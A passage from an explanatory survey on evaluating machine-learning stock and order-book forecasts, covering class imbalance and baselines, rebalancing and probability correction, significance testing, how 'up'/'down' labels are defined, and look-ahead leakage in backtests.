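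The imbalance can be much worse. Qureshi (2019), in *Investigating Limit Order Book Characteristics for Short Term Price Prediction*, forecast whether Amazon's mid-price would change at the very next order event. About 90% of the time it didn't. A neural network was 90.8% accurate without correctly identifying any rise or fall. A random forest was 91.2% accurate but correctly identified only 5% of the moves in one direction and 8% in the other.

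### Why a different threshold makes a different test

The threshold is the size of move beyond which a change counts as "up" or "down", and it alters the class balance as much as the horizon does. Nousi, Tsantekidis and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning for Forecasting Mid Price Movement using Limit Order Book Data*, used the same ten days of Finnish data and raised the threshold from one to two to three basis points as the horizon grew. They warn that small changes in the threshold shift the balance between the labels considerably. Two papers can therefore use the same shares, days and horizon and still have different baselines.

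In *Q-PhotoMarket*, Marchisio, Siraj and colleagues (2026) tested thousands of designs for neural networks that include a simulated light-based quantum circuit, using daily data for US shares, Indian shares and cryptocurrencies. The networks predicted whether the next day's return would exceed a threshold, which the researchers varied. About half of the returns exceeded a threshold of zero, but only 20% to 34% exceeded a threshold of 1%, depending on the market. Raising the threshold from zero to 1% therefore increases the accuracy of a rule that always answers "no" from about 50% to between 66% and 80%, so a network whose accuracy rose from 52% to 70% might have lost skill relative to that rule.

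Many of the networks ended up making the same predictions as that rule. Their probabilities for "yes" never reached 50%, so they predicted "no" every day, and their F1 and MCC were zero. This can happen without a fault in training. If the true chance of a rise above 1% varies between 10% and 35% from day to day, "no" is the likelier answer every day, and a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would have the same accuracy as the constant rule.

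Marchisio and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" day than to a randomly chosen "no" day. A useless ranking has an AUC of 0.5, whatever the class balance. On US shares, the average AUC rose from 0.500 to 0.528 as the threshold rose from zero to 1%. The network with the best record across their measures had an AUC of 0.573 and an MCC of exactly zero at the 1% threshold, so it ranked days a little better than chance but put them all in the same class.

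They suggest that large moves are easier to tell apart. Volatility could produce the same rise in AUC even if the network had no skill at predicting direction. If returns are normal with an average of zero, the chance of a return above 1% is 16% when the standard deviation is 1% and 31% when it is 2%. The chance of a return above zero is 50% in both cases. A network that only recognises volatile days will therefore have an AUC above 0.5 at the 1% threshold but not at zero, and large falls will be as common as large rises on the days it picks.

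The baseline for a score can change with the forecast horizon. *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the prices of seven cryptocurrencies 5, 10 and 15 seconds ahead and averages the F1 scores for "up" and "down", leaving out "stable". Guessing each class at random in proportion to its frequency scores 0.337 at 5 seconds and 0.362 at 15, which is half the share of examples that aren't stable. The paper's classifier scored 0.45 at both horizons, so its advantage over random guessing was smaller at 15 seconds.

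### Training on unbalanced labels

Researchers who want a network to predict the rare labels more often usually change the training in one of these ways:

- Class weights multiply the penalty for each example by a number that is larger for rare labels, usually in inverse proportion to the label's frequency. The FI-2010 counts in *Temporal Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (T-KAN) for High-Frequency Limit Order Book Forecasting* (2026) are 36,533, 138,391 and 37,135, with "stable" in the middle. Dividing the total by three times each count gives weights of 1.93, 0.51 and 1.90, so a mistake on a rare label costs almost four times as much as one on "stable".
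- Focal loss multiplies the usual cross-entropy by (1 − p)^λ, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label and λ is a setting, often 2. An example that the network already gets right with 90% confidence then counts for only 1% of its normal penalty, and one at 50% counts for a quarter. Easy "stable" examples lose most of their influence.
- Undersampling throws away examples of the common label until the labels are about equally frequent. It speeds up training, but the network sees less data.
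- Oversampling repeats examples of the rare labels, which can lead the network to memorise them. A variant called SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates new examples instead, by taking points between a rare example and its near neighbours. For prices, that means inventing market histories that never happened.

Class weighting, resampling and focal loss all change what the network's probabilities mean. Suppose rises make up 20% of days. On a day that looks like any other, an unweighted network should output 0.20 for "up". With a weight of 4 on rises, the output that minimises the penalty is 4 × 0.2/(4 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.50. Undersampling or oversampling to equal numbers has the same effect. With focal loss, two labels and λ = 2, the best output for a true chance of 20% is about 0.37. Focal loss moves outputs towards 0.5 from either side, so a probability above 0.5 still marks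 the more likely label, but the probabilities are closer to 0.5 than they should be.

### Turning the outputs back into probabilities

Undersampling is the simplest example of why a correction is needed. Suppose prices rose on 200 of 1,000 days. To balance the data, a researcher keeps all 200 rises and a random 200 of the other 800 days, or one in four. In the balanced data, a group of similar days to which the network gives an output of 0.5 might contain ten rises and ten other days. Those ten other days stand for forty in the original data, so the true share of rises in the group is ten out of fifty, or 20%.

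For any output *s* from a network that trained on two equally common labels, the corrected probability is

p = s × π / (s × π + (1 − s) × (1 − π))

where π is the natural share of rises. With π = 0.2, an output of 0.5 means 0.2, an output of 0.6 means 0.27, and an output of 0.8 means 0.5. If a trader needs a two-thirds chance of a rise to break even, the network's output has to reach 0.89.

With three labels, the correction multiplies each output by the label's natural share divided by its share in training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a network trained on balanced FI-2010 data gives 0.5 for "up", 0.3 for "stable" and 0.2 for "down" at the ten-event horizon, the corrected probabilities are 0.28, 0.60 and 0.12, and the most likely label changes from "up" to "stable".

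The correction assumes that only the frequency of the labels differs between training and use, and that the researcher knows the natural share. These assumptions don't always hold in markets. In Edward Manoharan and colleagues' data, "stable" made up 70% of the Bitcoin examples in the training period but 27% in the test period, at a horizon of five seconds, so even an unweighted network would have started from the wrong share.

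Leaving the classes unbalanced is often reasonable. In one comparison in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024), a study of SMOTE and its variants, not rebalancing did about as well as two rebalancing methods on precision and F1. The study also cites a finding that probabilities are more reliable without rebalancing, but notes that researchers can recalibrate the outputs afterwards.

### Keeping the test set as the market made it

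Test data must keep their natural class balance, even if the training data are rebalanced, because a trader encounters the classes in their natural proportions. In *Deep Learning for Digital Asset Limit Order Books*, Jha, De Paepe and colleagues (2020) report 71% accuracy in forecasting Bitcoin's mid-price two seconds ahead. Before both training and testing, they randomly removed "stable" examples, which cut the data from 4,219,932 examples to 1,681,407.

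If the three labels were equally common after the cut, "stable" made up about 73% of the original data, so always predicting "stable" would have been about 73% accurate on the real market. The network's published accuracy of 71% is not directly comparable because it was measured on the reduced data. The network was right on about 66% of rises and 61% of falls, so it must have been right on about 86% of stable examples to average 71%. With the original class balance, those rates give an accuracy of about 80%, seven points above always predicting "stable".

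Restoring the natural class balance raises the network's accuracy but makes its trading signals worse. On the reduced data, roughly one in ten of its "up" and "down" calls would come when the price was stable. On the real market, where stable moments are much more common, more than one in three would. Each of those calls would cost a trader the spread for no gain.

A trader also could not reproduce the reduced data, because removing stable moments requires knowing in advance that the price will be stable. When Edward Manoharan and colleagues kept only the most confident tenth of their classifier's forecasts, its score at five seconds rose from 0.45 to 0.56, but the baseline rose too, because confident forecasts are concentrated on moments when the price does move. To fix the baseline at about 0.5, they looked only at the third of examples with the largest actual moves. Among these, the most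 confident 1% of forecasts from a second version of their model had F1 scores of 0.88 for falls and 0.83 for rises. This fairly tests whether the model can predict the direction of a large move, but it does not show what hit rate a trader would get, because the selection of large moves also depends on what the price did afterwards.

### How much of the difference is luck

Measured accuracy is subject to sampling error even when it is compared with the right baseline. If a forecaster is right with probability *p* on each of *n* independent days, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 250, about a year of trading, that is 3.2 percentage points. Random guessing will therefore score between about 44% and 56% in most years. Liu's best hit rate, 56.3% on roughly a year of Apple data, is at the edge of that range even before allowing for the rising market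 or the number of models tried.

Testing many shares at once reduces the standard error of accuracy less than it would if the forecasts were independent. Five hundred shares over 250 days give 125,000 forecasts, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. If the outcomes of any two forecasts on the same day have a correlation of 0.3, each day's 500 forecasts are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.7 points. Overlapping horizons and neighbouring order-book events also reduce the effective sample size.

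The Pesaran–Timmermann test, which the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published in 1992, combines the baseline and the sampling error. It compares the accuracy with what the forecaster would have scored if the forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes, given how often the forecaster answered "up" and how often the price rose. Suppose the price rises on 135 of 250 days (54%) and a network answers "up" on 200 days (80%). By chance alone the two would agree on

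P* = 0.54 × 0.80 + 0.46 × 0.20 = 0.524

of days. Suppose the network is right on 141 days, or 56.4%. Against a coin flip, that is (0.564 − 0.5)/0.0316 = 2.02 standard errors, which most papers would report as significant. The test instead uses

S = (P − P*) / √(V(P) − V(P*))

where P is the measured accuracy. The two variances are

V(P) = P*(1 − P*)/n

V(P*) = [(2a − 1)² b(1 − b) + (2b − 1)² a(1 − a)]/n + 4ab(1 − a)(1 − b)/n²

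with *a* the share of days on which the price rose and *b* the share of "up" forecasts. Here V(P) is 0.000998 and V(P*) is 0.000364, so the bottom line is 0.0252 and S is 0.040/0.0252 = 1.59. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs 1.64, so the result is no longer significant.

The score is undefined for a network that always answers "up", because the numerator and denominator are both zero. For two labels, S is almost exactly the MCC times √n. The network in the example has an MCC of 0.10, and 0.10 × √250 is about 1.6. Readers can use this to check a published MCC quickly, since on 250 independent days anything below about 0.10 could easily be luck. The test assumes that the days are independent, so it will exaggerate the significance of results on overlapping 30-day forecasts or consecutive order-book events.

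### Whether rebalancing improves trading returns

Most evidence on rebalancing for price forecasts concerns classification scores rather than profit. *Label Unbalance in High-frequency Trading* (2025) used 20 trading days of data on six Chinese futures, including gold, nickel and fuel oil. The label was "up" or "down" only if the price moved by more than the trading fee within about a minute, which left about 80% of examples in the middle. Class weights gave the best results, while undersampling and focal loss sometimes did worse than no correction. The test of undersampling may not have been fair, because the paper describes dropping one-eighth of the middle examples in each pass through the data, which would leave seven for every rise. Equal numbers would require dropping seven-eighths. The rule for stopping training also used accuracy, which favours the common label.

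Qureshi's results with SMOTE on Amazon were also mixed. The random forest's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.2%, and its F1 averaged over the labels rose only from 0.399 to 0.413. The neural network went from always predicting "stable" to almost always predicting one of the rare labels, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%.

In *Can Deep Learning Predict Risky Retail Investors?* (2018), the networks predicted which of a broker's clients were high-risk traders. Applying SMOTE to only the training data improved every classifier and raised the profit and loss figures by a wide margin. Clients' trading habits are probably much more stable than price patterns, so the result may not carry over to price forecasts.

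Rebalancing may help little in price forecasting. With two labels, training with a weight of *w* on rises and trading when the output exceeds 0.5 is nearly the same as training without weights and trading when the output exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). For a weight of 4, that threshold is 0.2. Comparing weighted and unweighted networks at a threshold of 0.5 therefore mostly measures the effect of trading more often. Weights could still help if they lead a small network to use its limited capacity on the moments that matter. *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (2020) proposes setting weights by the real cost of each kind of mistake instead of by frequency, which is closer to a trader's problem.

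A fair experiment would train one network on the same walk-forward periods with no correction, with class weights, with focal loss, and with under- and oversampling, each from several random starting points. The researcher would use a validation period to choose a separate cut-off for each version so that all of them trade equally often, then run them on the next period, with its natural class balance, and compare their daily returns after costs. If the unweighted network with a lower cut-off earned as much as the others, rebalancing would have added nothing beyond what a change of cut-off could achieve. The test would have to be long. If the daily difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.5% and the true gain is 0.02% a day, it would take 2,500 trading days, or about ten years, for the gain to reach two standard errors above zero.

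## How the "up" and "down" labels are defined

The labelling formula affects a score as much as the threshold and the horizon do. It determines which price changes count, and with some formulas part of the change has already happened when the network makes its forecast. The same moment can therefore be labelled "up" under one formula and "stable" under another.

### The main formulas

Each formula computes a percentage change in price and compares it with a threshold. A change above the threshold is "up", a change below minus the threshold is "down", and anything between is "stable". The formulas differ in the two prices that they compare:

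- The next-period change compares the current price, p(t), with the price one horizon later, p(t + h). Most daily forecasts use it, often with a threshold of zero, so that only the sign matters.
- The future average against the current price is (m₊ − p(t)) / p(t), where m₊ is the average of the next *k* mid-prices. Ntakaris, Magris and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data*, used it to label FI-2010.
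- The future average against the past average is (m₊ − m₋) / m₋, where m₋ is the average of the last *k* mid-prices, including the current one. Zhang and colleagues used it for DeepLOB's tests on London shares.
- Berti and Kasneci (2025), in *TLOB*, also compare two averages, but they separate the length of the averaging window from the horizon. Their past average covers the prices from t − k to t, and their future average covers those from t + h − k to t + h. In the older version *k* is also the horizon, so short horizons get too little smoothing and long ones too much.

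Suppose the last five prices were 100, 100, 100, 101 and 102, and the price then stays at 102.

| Label | Prices compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Next-period change | 102 and 102 | 0 |
| Future average against current price | 102 and 102 | 0 |
| Future average against past average, five prices each | 102 and 100.6 | +1.39% |
| TLOB label, two prices in each window | 102 and 101.5 | +0.49% |

The past-and-future average labels this moment "up", so a network that predicts "up" is scored as correct. But someone who buys at 102 earns nothing, because the price has already finished rising.

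### How much of the label has already happened

The top of the past-and-future formula splits into two parts:

m₊ − m₋ = (m₊ − p(t)) + (p(t) − m₋)

Only the first part is a forecast, because anyone with the price history can calculate the second. If the price is a random walk with steps of equal variance, the variance of the first part is (k + 1)(2k + 1)/(6k) times that of one step, and the variance of the second is (k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k) times that of one step. With k = 20 these multiples are 7.2 and 6.2, so 46% of the variance in the label is already known, and this share approaches half as k grows.

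A forecaster can therefore score well on a random walk, which nobody can predict, by answering "up" when the current price is well above its recent average and "down" when it is well below. The table compares estimates of that score, for normally distributed steps, with published results. The London rows assume three equally common labels. The Apple rows use the label of Schaurecker and colleagues, which follows TLOB's, with ten prices in each window and a threshold of half the average size of the change.

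| Data and measure | Horizon | Share of the label already known | Score on a random walk | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London shares, accuracy | 20 updates | 46% | 57% | 70.2% |
| | 50 updates | 49% | 58% | 63.9% |
| | 100 updates | 49% | 59% | 61.5% |
| Apple, macro F1 | 10 samples | 43% | 0.56 | 0.667 |
| | 20 samples | 17% | 0.46 | 0.537 |
| | 50 samples | 6% | 0.40 | 0.445 |
| | 100 samples | 3% | 0.38 | 0.400 |

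This estimate puts the baseline for DeepLOB's London results at nearly 60%, compared with about one-third for a constant answer. At the longest horizon, the network beats this baseline by about three points. The estimate is rough because real mid-prices move in half-cent or half-penny jumps and often don't move at all, so the true figure for each share could be several points higher or lower. Even so, it suggests that already-known past prices account for most of the accuracy above a constant guess at the longer horizons, and for more than half of it at the shortest.

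It also weakens the best evidence that DeepLOB learned general patterns, which was its nearly equal accuracy on five shares that were not in its training data. The label is calculated the same way for every share, so a network that had learned only to compare the price with its recent average would do just as well on new shares. The trading simulation is better evidence, even though it assumes free trades at the mid-price, because trading on that comparison earns nothing on average when prices follow a random walk.

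Some of the researchers who introduced the past average have since dropped it. Tsantekidis, Passalis and colleagues (2018), in *Using Deep Learning for price prediction*, write that it made the problem "significantly easier" because the average is slow to catch up with sudden price changes. They replaced it with the current mid-price. An LSTM that read raw order-book values then had a macro F1 of 0.35 for predictions ten events ahead and 0.34 for fifty, about the same as random guessing. In an earlier paper, with the past average in the label, an LSTM had scored 0.66 and 0.61 on the same five Finnish companies. With better inputs, their best network reached 0.44 and 0.47 on the new labels.

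The label probably doesn't explain all of that fall. When Prata and colleagues rebuilt the earlier LSTM and tested it on FI-2010, whose labels contain no past average, it still averaged 0.63. The two tests also differed in their thresholds, event sampling and network training.

A label without a past average can be easy to forecast but unprofitable to trade on. Ntakaris and colleagues print part of the order book for the steel company Outokumpu on 1 June 2010. The best bid was €12.61, for only 17 shares, and the next was €12.60, for 2,800. The best ask was €12.63, so the mid-price was €12.62. Less than a tenth of a second later, a seller took the 17 shares and offered more at €12.61, and the mid-price fell 12 basis points to €12.605. A network could learn to predict that a bid for 17 shares is about to disappear. But a trader acting on that forecast would have sold 17 shares at €12.61 and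 any others at €12.60, then paid €12.61 to buy them back.

### The case for smoothing

Zhang and colleagues defend using the past average because the labels flipped often when they smoothed only the future prices of the London shares. They argue that a network trained on such labels would trade needlessly and pay more in costs. Tsantekidis and colleagues also think some smoothing is necessary, because otherwise even the smallest change from one period to the next would count as a rise or fall.

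Both arguments support smoothing the training labels. An average of several future prices is less noisy than a single price, so a network may learn more from it. But the arguments don't justify scoring the network on the smoothed label, because the trader's profit depends on the price after the purchase. A trading rule can also reduce trading without the past average, by ignoring weak forecasts or by holding a position until the opposite signal arrives, as in DeepLOB's simulation.

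Edward Manoharan and colleagues use a label closer to what a trader could earn. They start from the first mid-price after a short delay, which represents the time an order takes to arrive, and measure the change to the average of the last ten mid-prices before the horizon ends. The label excludes any rise that finishes before the order arrives.

### What the threshold means

Researchers usually choose the threshold to make the labels equally common, not to pick out moves worth trading. Prata and colleagues point out that FI-2010 uses the same threshold at every horizon, although it was chosen to balance the labels at a horizon of fifty events. They add that using one threshold for five different shares labels the quieter ones "stable" too often.

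Ntakaris and colleagues give the FI-2010 threshold as 0.002, and Berti and Kasneci repeat it as a fraction, which would make it 0.2%. The label counts suggest that it is 0.002%, or 0.2 basis points. Tsantekidis and colleagues used the same five shares and a horizon of 100 events, and found that a threshold of 0.002% made 19% of examples "stable" and one of 0.035% made 66% "stable". In FI-2010, 25% of examples are "stable", which is far too few for a threshold of 0.2%.

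The 0.2 basis point threshold is so low that almost any price move counts as "up" or "down". For Outokumpu, priced at €12.62, half a cent is 4 basis points. The 100-event label averages ten future prices, so if one of them is half a cent higher and the rest are unchanged, the average rises by 0.4 basis points and the label is "up". The spread at the time was two cents, or 16 basis points.

Later order-book papers also mostly use small thresholds. For the five London shares that DeepLOB trained on, Zhang and Zohren set a separate threshold for each share and horizon, between 0.1 and 1.2 basis points, to keep the labels roughly balanced. *LOBERT* (2025), which adapts a language-model design to order-book messages, raises the threshold with the logarithm of the horizon. Its threshold is zero at ten messages, 0.23 ticks at fifty and 0.33 ticks at a hundred, where a tick is the smallest price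 step the exchange allows. All three are smaller than the spread, which is at least one tick.

Tsantekidis and colleagues are an exception. They aimed for about 20% "up", 20% "down" and 60% "stable" labels, arguing that a strategy that trades as often as it pauses would incur enormous commissions. Their target is still a choice about how often to trade, and it doesn't guarantee that any one price move covers the cost of trading on it.

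### A threshold as large as the spread

Berti and Kasneci tested what happens when the threshold reflects a trading cost. Their network, also called TLOB, is a transformer with one kind of attention that compares snapshots of the order book across time and another that compares the prices and volumes within the book. A small fully connected network then mixes the results. They trained it on FI-2010 with the original labels, and on Intel and Tesla shares from January 2015 and Bitcoin from January 2023 with their own label. For Intel and Tesla, they took a snapshot of the book after every 500 shares traded, used 17 days for training and tested on the last two.

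The table gives F1 scores in percent. In the first four rows, the threshold is the one that balances the labels.

| Data | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI-2010 | 81.6 | 82.7 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Intel | 80.2 | 72.8 | 62.1 | 50.1 |
| Bitcoin | 74.7 | 61.7 | 48.5 | 41.5 |
| Tesla | 60.5 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| Tesla, threshold equal to the average spread | not tested | not tested | 41.4 | 36.5 |

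Scores rise with the horizon only on FI-2010. This pattern, like DeepLOB's results on FI-2010, probably comes from how the dataset's creators built it, and the score of 92.8 is weak evidence of how well models forecast in general.

With the threshold equal to the average spread, the F1 score on Tesla fell by about two points at a horizon of 50 and three at 100, and was 30.8 at 200. Berti and Kasneci think label imbalance probably caused the fall. If their F1 is a macro average, though, random guessing scores about 33, so the network had no measurable skill at 200 and very little at 100.

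The excluded horizons and stocks are more revealing than the fall in the score. At the shorter horizons, about 99% of Tesla's moves were smaller than the spread. For Intel, the figure was 99.99%, which made the test impossible. The network's F1 of 80 on Intel, its best result outside FI-2010, therefore almost entirely reflects predictions of moves too small to cover the cost of crossing the spread.

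They also looked at whether prices have become harder to forecast. At a horizon of 50, TLOB's F1 on Intel was 66.9 for 21 June 2012 and 60.2 for 30 January 2015, and they attribute the difference to growing market efficiency. They justify using a single day from 2012 by noting that it contains hundreds of thousands of orders. But orders on the same day share the same news and volatility, so the test compares two days rather than two periods, and the gap could arise because one day was quieter than the other. Growing efficiency is a plausible explanation, since the profits of Fischer and Krauss's daily strategy also faded, but this result is weak evidence for it.

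### Thresholds taken from the test period

A balanced threshold depends on how much prices moved, and researchers often calculate it from the test data. Schaurecker and colleagues computed theirs from the whole test sequence. They disclose this and warn against reading the scores as achievable in live trading, where the threshold would have to come from past data. The networks never receive the threshold as an input, so this is a milder problem than giving them future prices.

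Recalculating the threshold on the test data hides one difficulty of live trading. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold on a training period so that a third of price changes are "stable", and volatility then doubles. If changes are normally distributed, only 17% will be "stable" in the test period, and a network trained on the calmer period will predict "stable" too often. Recalculating the threshold makes a third of the changes "stable" again, so the test score doesn't reflect this problem.

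*StochLOB* (2026) avoids this in its cryptocurrency tests by calculating the threshold from the training period alone. Edward Manoharan and colleagues do the same for each currency and horizon, and scale the threshold to volatility.

### Datasets without the small moves

Some daily datasets leave out small moves. The best known is the one Xu and Cohen built in 2018 for a network called StockNet, described in *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices*. It covers 88 heavily traded US shares over 2014 and 2015. They labelled a day "down" if the next close was at least 0.5% lower and "up" if it was more than 0.55% higher, and they removed the 38.72% of examples in between. They chose the cut-offs to balance the labels, which split 49.78% to 50.22%. They removed the small moves before splitting the data, so the 3,720 test examples contain none either.

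Later papers used the same filter. *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to the same data and to a second set of 50 US shares, and its network predicted 57.20% of examples correctly on the first set and 53.05% on the second. *Spatiotemporal Transformer for Stock Movement Prediction* (2023) and *Ploutos* (2024), which forecasts with a language model, used the same cut-offs.

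The filter depends on the next day's return, so no trader could apply it. Each evening, a trader has to decide about all 88 shares without knowing which will move by more than half a percent. If the network with 57.20% accuracy did no better than chance on the examples the filter removes, its accuracy on all days would be 0.613 × 57.2 + 0.387 × 50, or 54.4%.

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) justifies the filter by noting that small moves are hard to profit from after costs, but a trader also pays those costs on days when the price moves little. If returns are roughly normal, a filter that removes 38.7% of them leaves moves averaging about 1.2%. At 57.2% accuracy, a trade on those moves earns (0.572 − 0.428) × 1.2%, or 0.17%. Assuming the network gains nothing on the small moves, the average over all trades is 0.11%. Buying and selling at five basis points each costs 0.10%, which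 leaves a profit of 0.07% per trade on the filtered data and less than 0.01% in the real market.

Removing small moves only from the training data would be harmless, and might help by taking out noisy examples. The alternative is to keep small moves as a third label, which Xu and Cohen mention as common practice. They left out the third label because they wanted to test two-way classification of moves that social media could explain. Their filter suits that question, but the accuracy measured with it isn't the accuracy of a trading signal.

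### Labels built from a trade

The formulas so far look at prices over a fixed period, while real traders often close a position early, after a set gain or loss. The fund manager and researcher Marcos López de Prado proposed the triple-barrier method to match this. *Application of supervised learning models in the Chinese futures market* (2023) describes it as follows:

1. Set an upper barrier above the current price, where the trader would take a profit, and a lower one, where the trader would accept a loss. Scale the distance of both to the asset's recent or expected volatility.
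2. Set a time limit.
3. Follow the price and see which barrier it reaches first. The label is 1 for the upper barrier, −1 for the lower barrier and 0 if time runs out.

Suppose a share is at $100, the barriers are at $102 and $98, and the limit is five days. The next closes are $101, $102.50, $99, $97 and $96. The label is "up" because a trader who had bought at $100 would have taken the profit on the second day, even though the price falls 4% over the five days.

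The barriers start from the current price, so the label contains no past rise. It also ties accuracy more closely to profit. If both barriers are a distance *b* from the price and a round trip costs *c*, a trade that reaches a barrier breaks even at a hit rate of

½ + c/(2b)

With a cost of 0.1%, the break-even accuracy is 50.6% for barriers of 9% and 60% for barriers of 0.5%. *Market-Derived Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2025) prefers barrier labels because they follow the whole price path and resemble real trading. The paper also says the method reduces lookahead bias (the accidental use of future information), which is doubtful, since every label depends on future prices.

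Researchers can set the barriers as arbitrarily as any other threshold. *Stock Price Prediction Using Triple Barrier Labeling and Raw OHLCV Data* (2025), which uses Korean shares, tried various settings and chose a 29-day limit with 9% barriers because these gave the most balanced labels: 34.89% reached the profit barrier, 28.95% the loss barrier and 36.16% neither. Daily data also don't show which barrier a share touched first if it touched both in one day. The paper labels those days "no move", although a trader would have made a clear gain or loss.

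*Using a Deep Learning Model to Simulate Human Stock Trader's Methods* (2023) used such labels in a backtest with a commission of 0.015% per trade and a tax of 0.20% on profitable trades. It warns that testing many combinations of barriers and cut-offs risks selecting one that did well by luck. It assumes that every trade closes exactly at its barrier, for a gain or loss of 10% or 20%. A share that opens far below the stop-loss after bad news would lose more than that.

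*Multi-task Meta Label Correction for Time Series Prediction* (2023) argues that thresholds set by hand are unreliable on noisy data. It computes a second label from the average future change and treats an example as clean only when the two labels agree. This is reasonable for training, but testing only on the clean examples would repeat StockNet's mistake, because whether the labels agree depends on future prices.

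### A test that would settle the matter

None of these studies isolates the effect of the label on profit. Berti and Kasneci changed the threshold but did not simulate trading, and Tsantekidis and colleagues changed other things along with the label. A decisive test would hold the rest fixed:

1. Take several months of order-book data for a mix of shares, some with a spread of one tick and some with wider ones.
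2. Train copies of one network on each label: the next-period change, the future average against the current price, the past-and-future average, the TLOB version and the triple barrier. Set every threshold from the training period, and use several random starting points for each.
3. Add a forecaster with no network, which only compares the current price with its recent average.
4. Score every version on the same outcome, the change in price from the moment an order could arrive to the end of the horizon.
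5. Give every version the same trading rule, buying at the ask and selling at the bid, and choose each version's cut-off on a validation period so that all of them trade equally often.

If the network trained on the past-and-future average earned the most, Zhang and colleagues would be right that smoothing gives better signals, regardless of its effect on accuracy. If that network did better only when scored on its own label, and the forecaster without a network nearly matched it on that label, most of its published accuracy would have come from price moves that had already happened.

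## Information from the future inside a backtest

The labels in a backtest have to come from the future because they record what the price did next, but everything else has to come from before the trade. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones doesn't guarantee this, since a test example dated Monday can still contain Tuesday's prices if the researcher smoothed or averaged the data first.

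A backtest is valid only if a trader could have made every simulated decision at the time, using only inputs that were already available and trading at a later price. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, distinguishes the period a figure describes from the time it became available. For example, the US government publishes the March unemployment rate in April, so a forecast made on 31 March can't use it. Companies also correct old accounts, and a database may keep only the corrected figures. Delaying the use of accounts by several months, as Gu and colleagues did, doesn't solve that problem.

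Daily prices have the same problem on a smaller scale. A dataset usually stores a day's opening price in the same row as its high, low, close and volume, although only the opening price is known when the market opens. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) gives the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole day.

### One rule changed at a time

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how much each kind of mistake adds to a backtest's Sharpe ratio. They ran every backtest once with valid rules and again with one rule broken, keeping the data, dates, model, trading rule and costs the same. The leakage gain is the difference between the two yearly Sharpe ratios.

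The study tested six models on each year from 2016 to 2024, using daily prices and volumes from 2010 to 2024 for 439 large US companies and 186 large Chinese ones. The models were a momentum rule that ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days, ridge regression, LightGBM, a small network that also uses data on related shares, an LSTM and a transformer. The five trained models forecast returns over 5 or 20 days.

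In the valid version, the model sees data up to the close of one day, and the trading rule buys the top-ranked tenth of shares at the next day's open. The five broken versions were:

- Centred features. Each rolling statistic, such as an average return over recent days, runs three days past the date it carries.
- Same-day-open fills. The model sees the whole day's prices and volume, then buys at that day's opening price.
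- Global normalisation. The researcher rescales the inputs with averages and standard deviations from the whole dataset instead of the training period.
- Two-sided relations. The model decides which shares are related from correlations over about six months on either side of the start of the month.
- Same-day-close fills. The model sees the closing price and buys at that same price.

The table shows results for US shares at the 5-day horizon, with costs of five basis points. The first column of numbers is the valid Sharpe ratio, and each of the others is the gain from breaking one rule.

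| Model | Valid ratio | Centred features | Same-day open | Global normalisation | Two-sided relations | Same-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| LightGBM | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Network with related shares | 0.33 | +18.83 | +21.06 | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
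| LSTM | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.38 | +0.26 | +0.41 |

With centred features, ridge regression has a yearly ratio of average return to standard deviation of about 20, or about 1.27 per day. If returns are normal, it makes money on nine days in ten. The gains from leakage were about as large in China and at the 20-day horizon. For the five trained models, they were positive in all nine years in every case but one. They also remained when trading costs were higher. At 50 basis points, valid ridge regression on US shares had a ratio of −2.43, while both leaky versions were above 14.

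A little future information can inflate a backtest's results, as the momentum rule shows. The rule has no rolling statistics for the centring to change, so its first gain is zero. But when it buys at the open using a ranking that includes that day's close, one of the 20 days in the ranking is in the future, which raised its ratio from 0.49 to 5.90.

### What the benchmark changes in the usual advice

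The usual advice is to split the data by date and calculate any rescaling from the training period alone. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* lists normalising the whole series before the split as a source of leakage. This leakage hardly mattered in the benchmark, where the average gain across the four nonlinear models was 0.09 on US shares and −0.01 on Chinese ones.

Rescaling each input with one average and one standard deviation from the whole dataset probably affects results little, because it changes every share on every day in the same way. A decision tree makes the same splits after such a change, and a ridge regression changes only slightly. Other kinds of rescaling might have a larger effect. Suppose a researcher divides each share's price by its highest price in the whole dataset. If the result is 0.2 on a day when the share is at its highest price so far, the price will later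 reach five times that level. Researchers should still use only the training period for rescaling, since this takes no extra effort. But a reader with limited time should first check how a paper computed its rolling inputs and what price its backtest assumed for trades.

The small gains still matter when a paper compares models. At the 20-day horizon, the valid ratios of ridge regression and LightGBM on US shares were 0.79 and 0.78, so a gain of 0.1 could easily change the ranking. The transformer's gains of 0.26 to 0.41 are larger than most differences between models, but they may be partly chance. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained their LSTM and transformer with a single pass through at most 12,000 examples, so the results are also weak evidence of how well larger networks could forecast.

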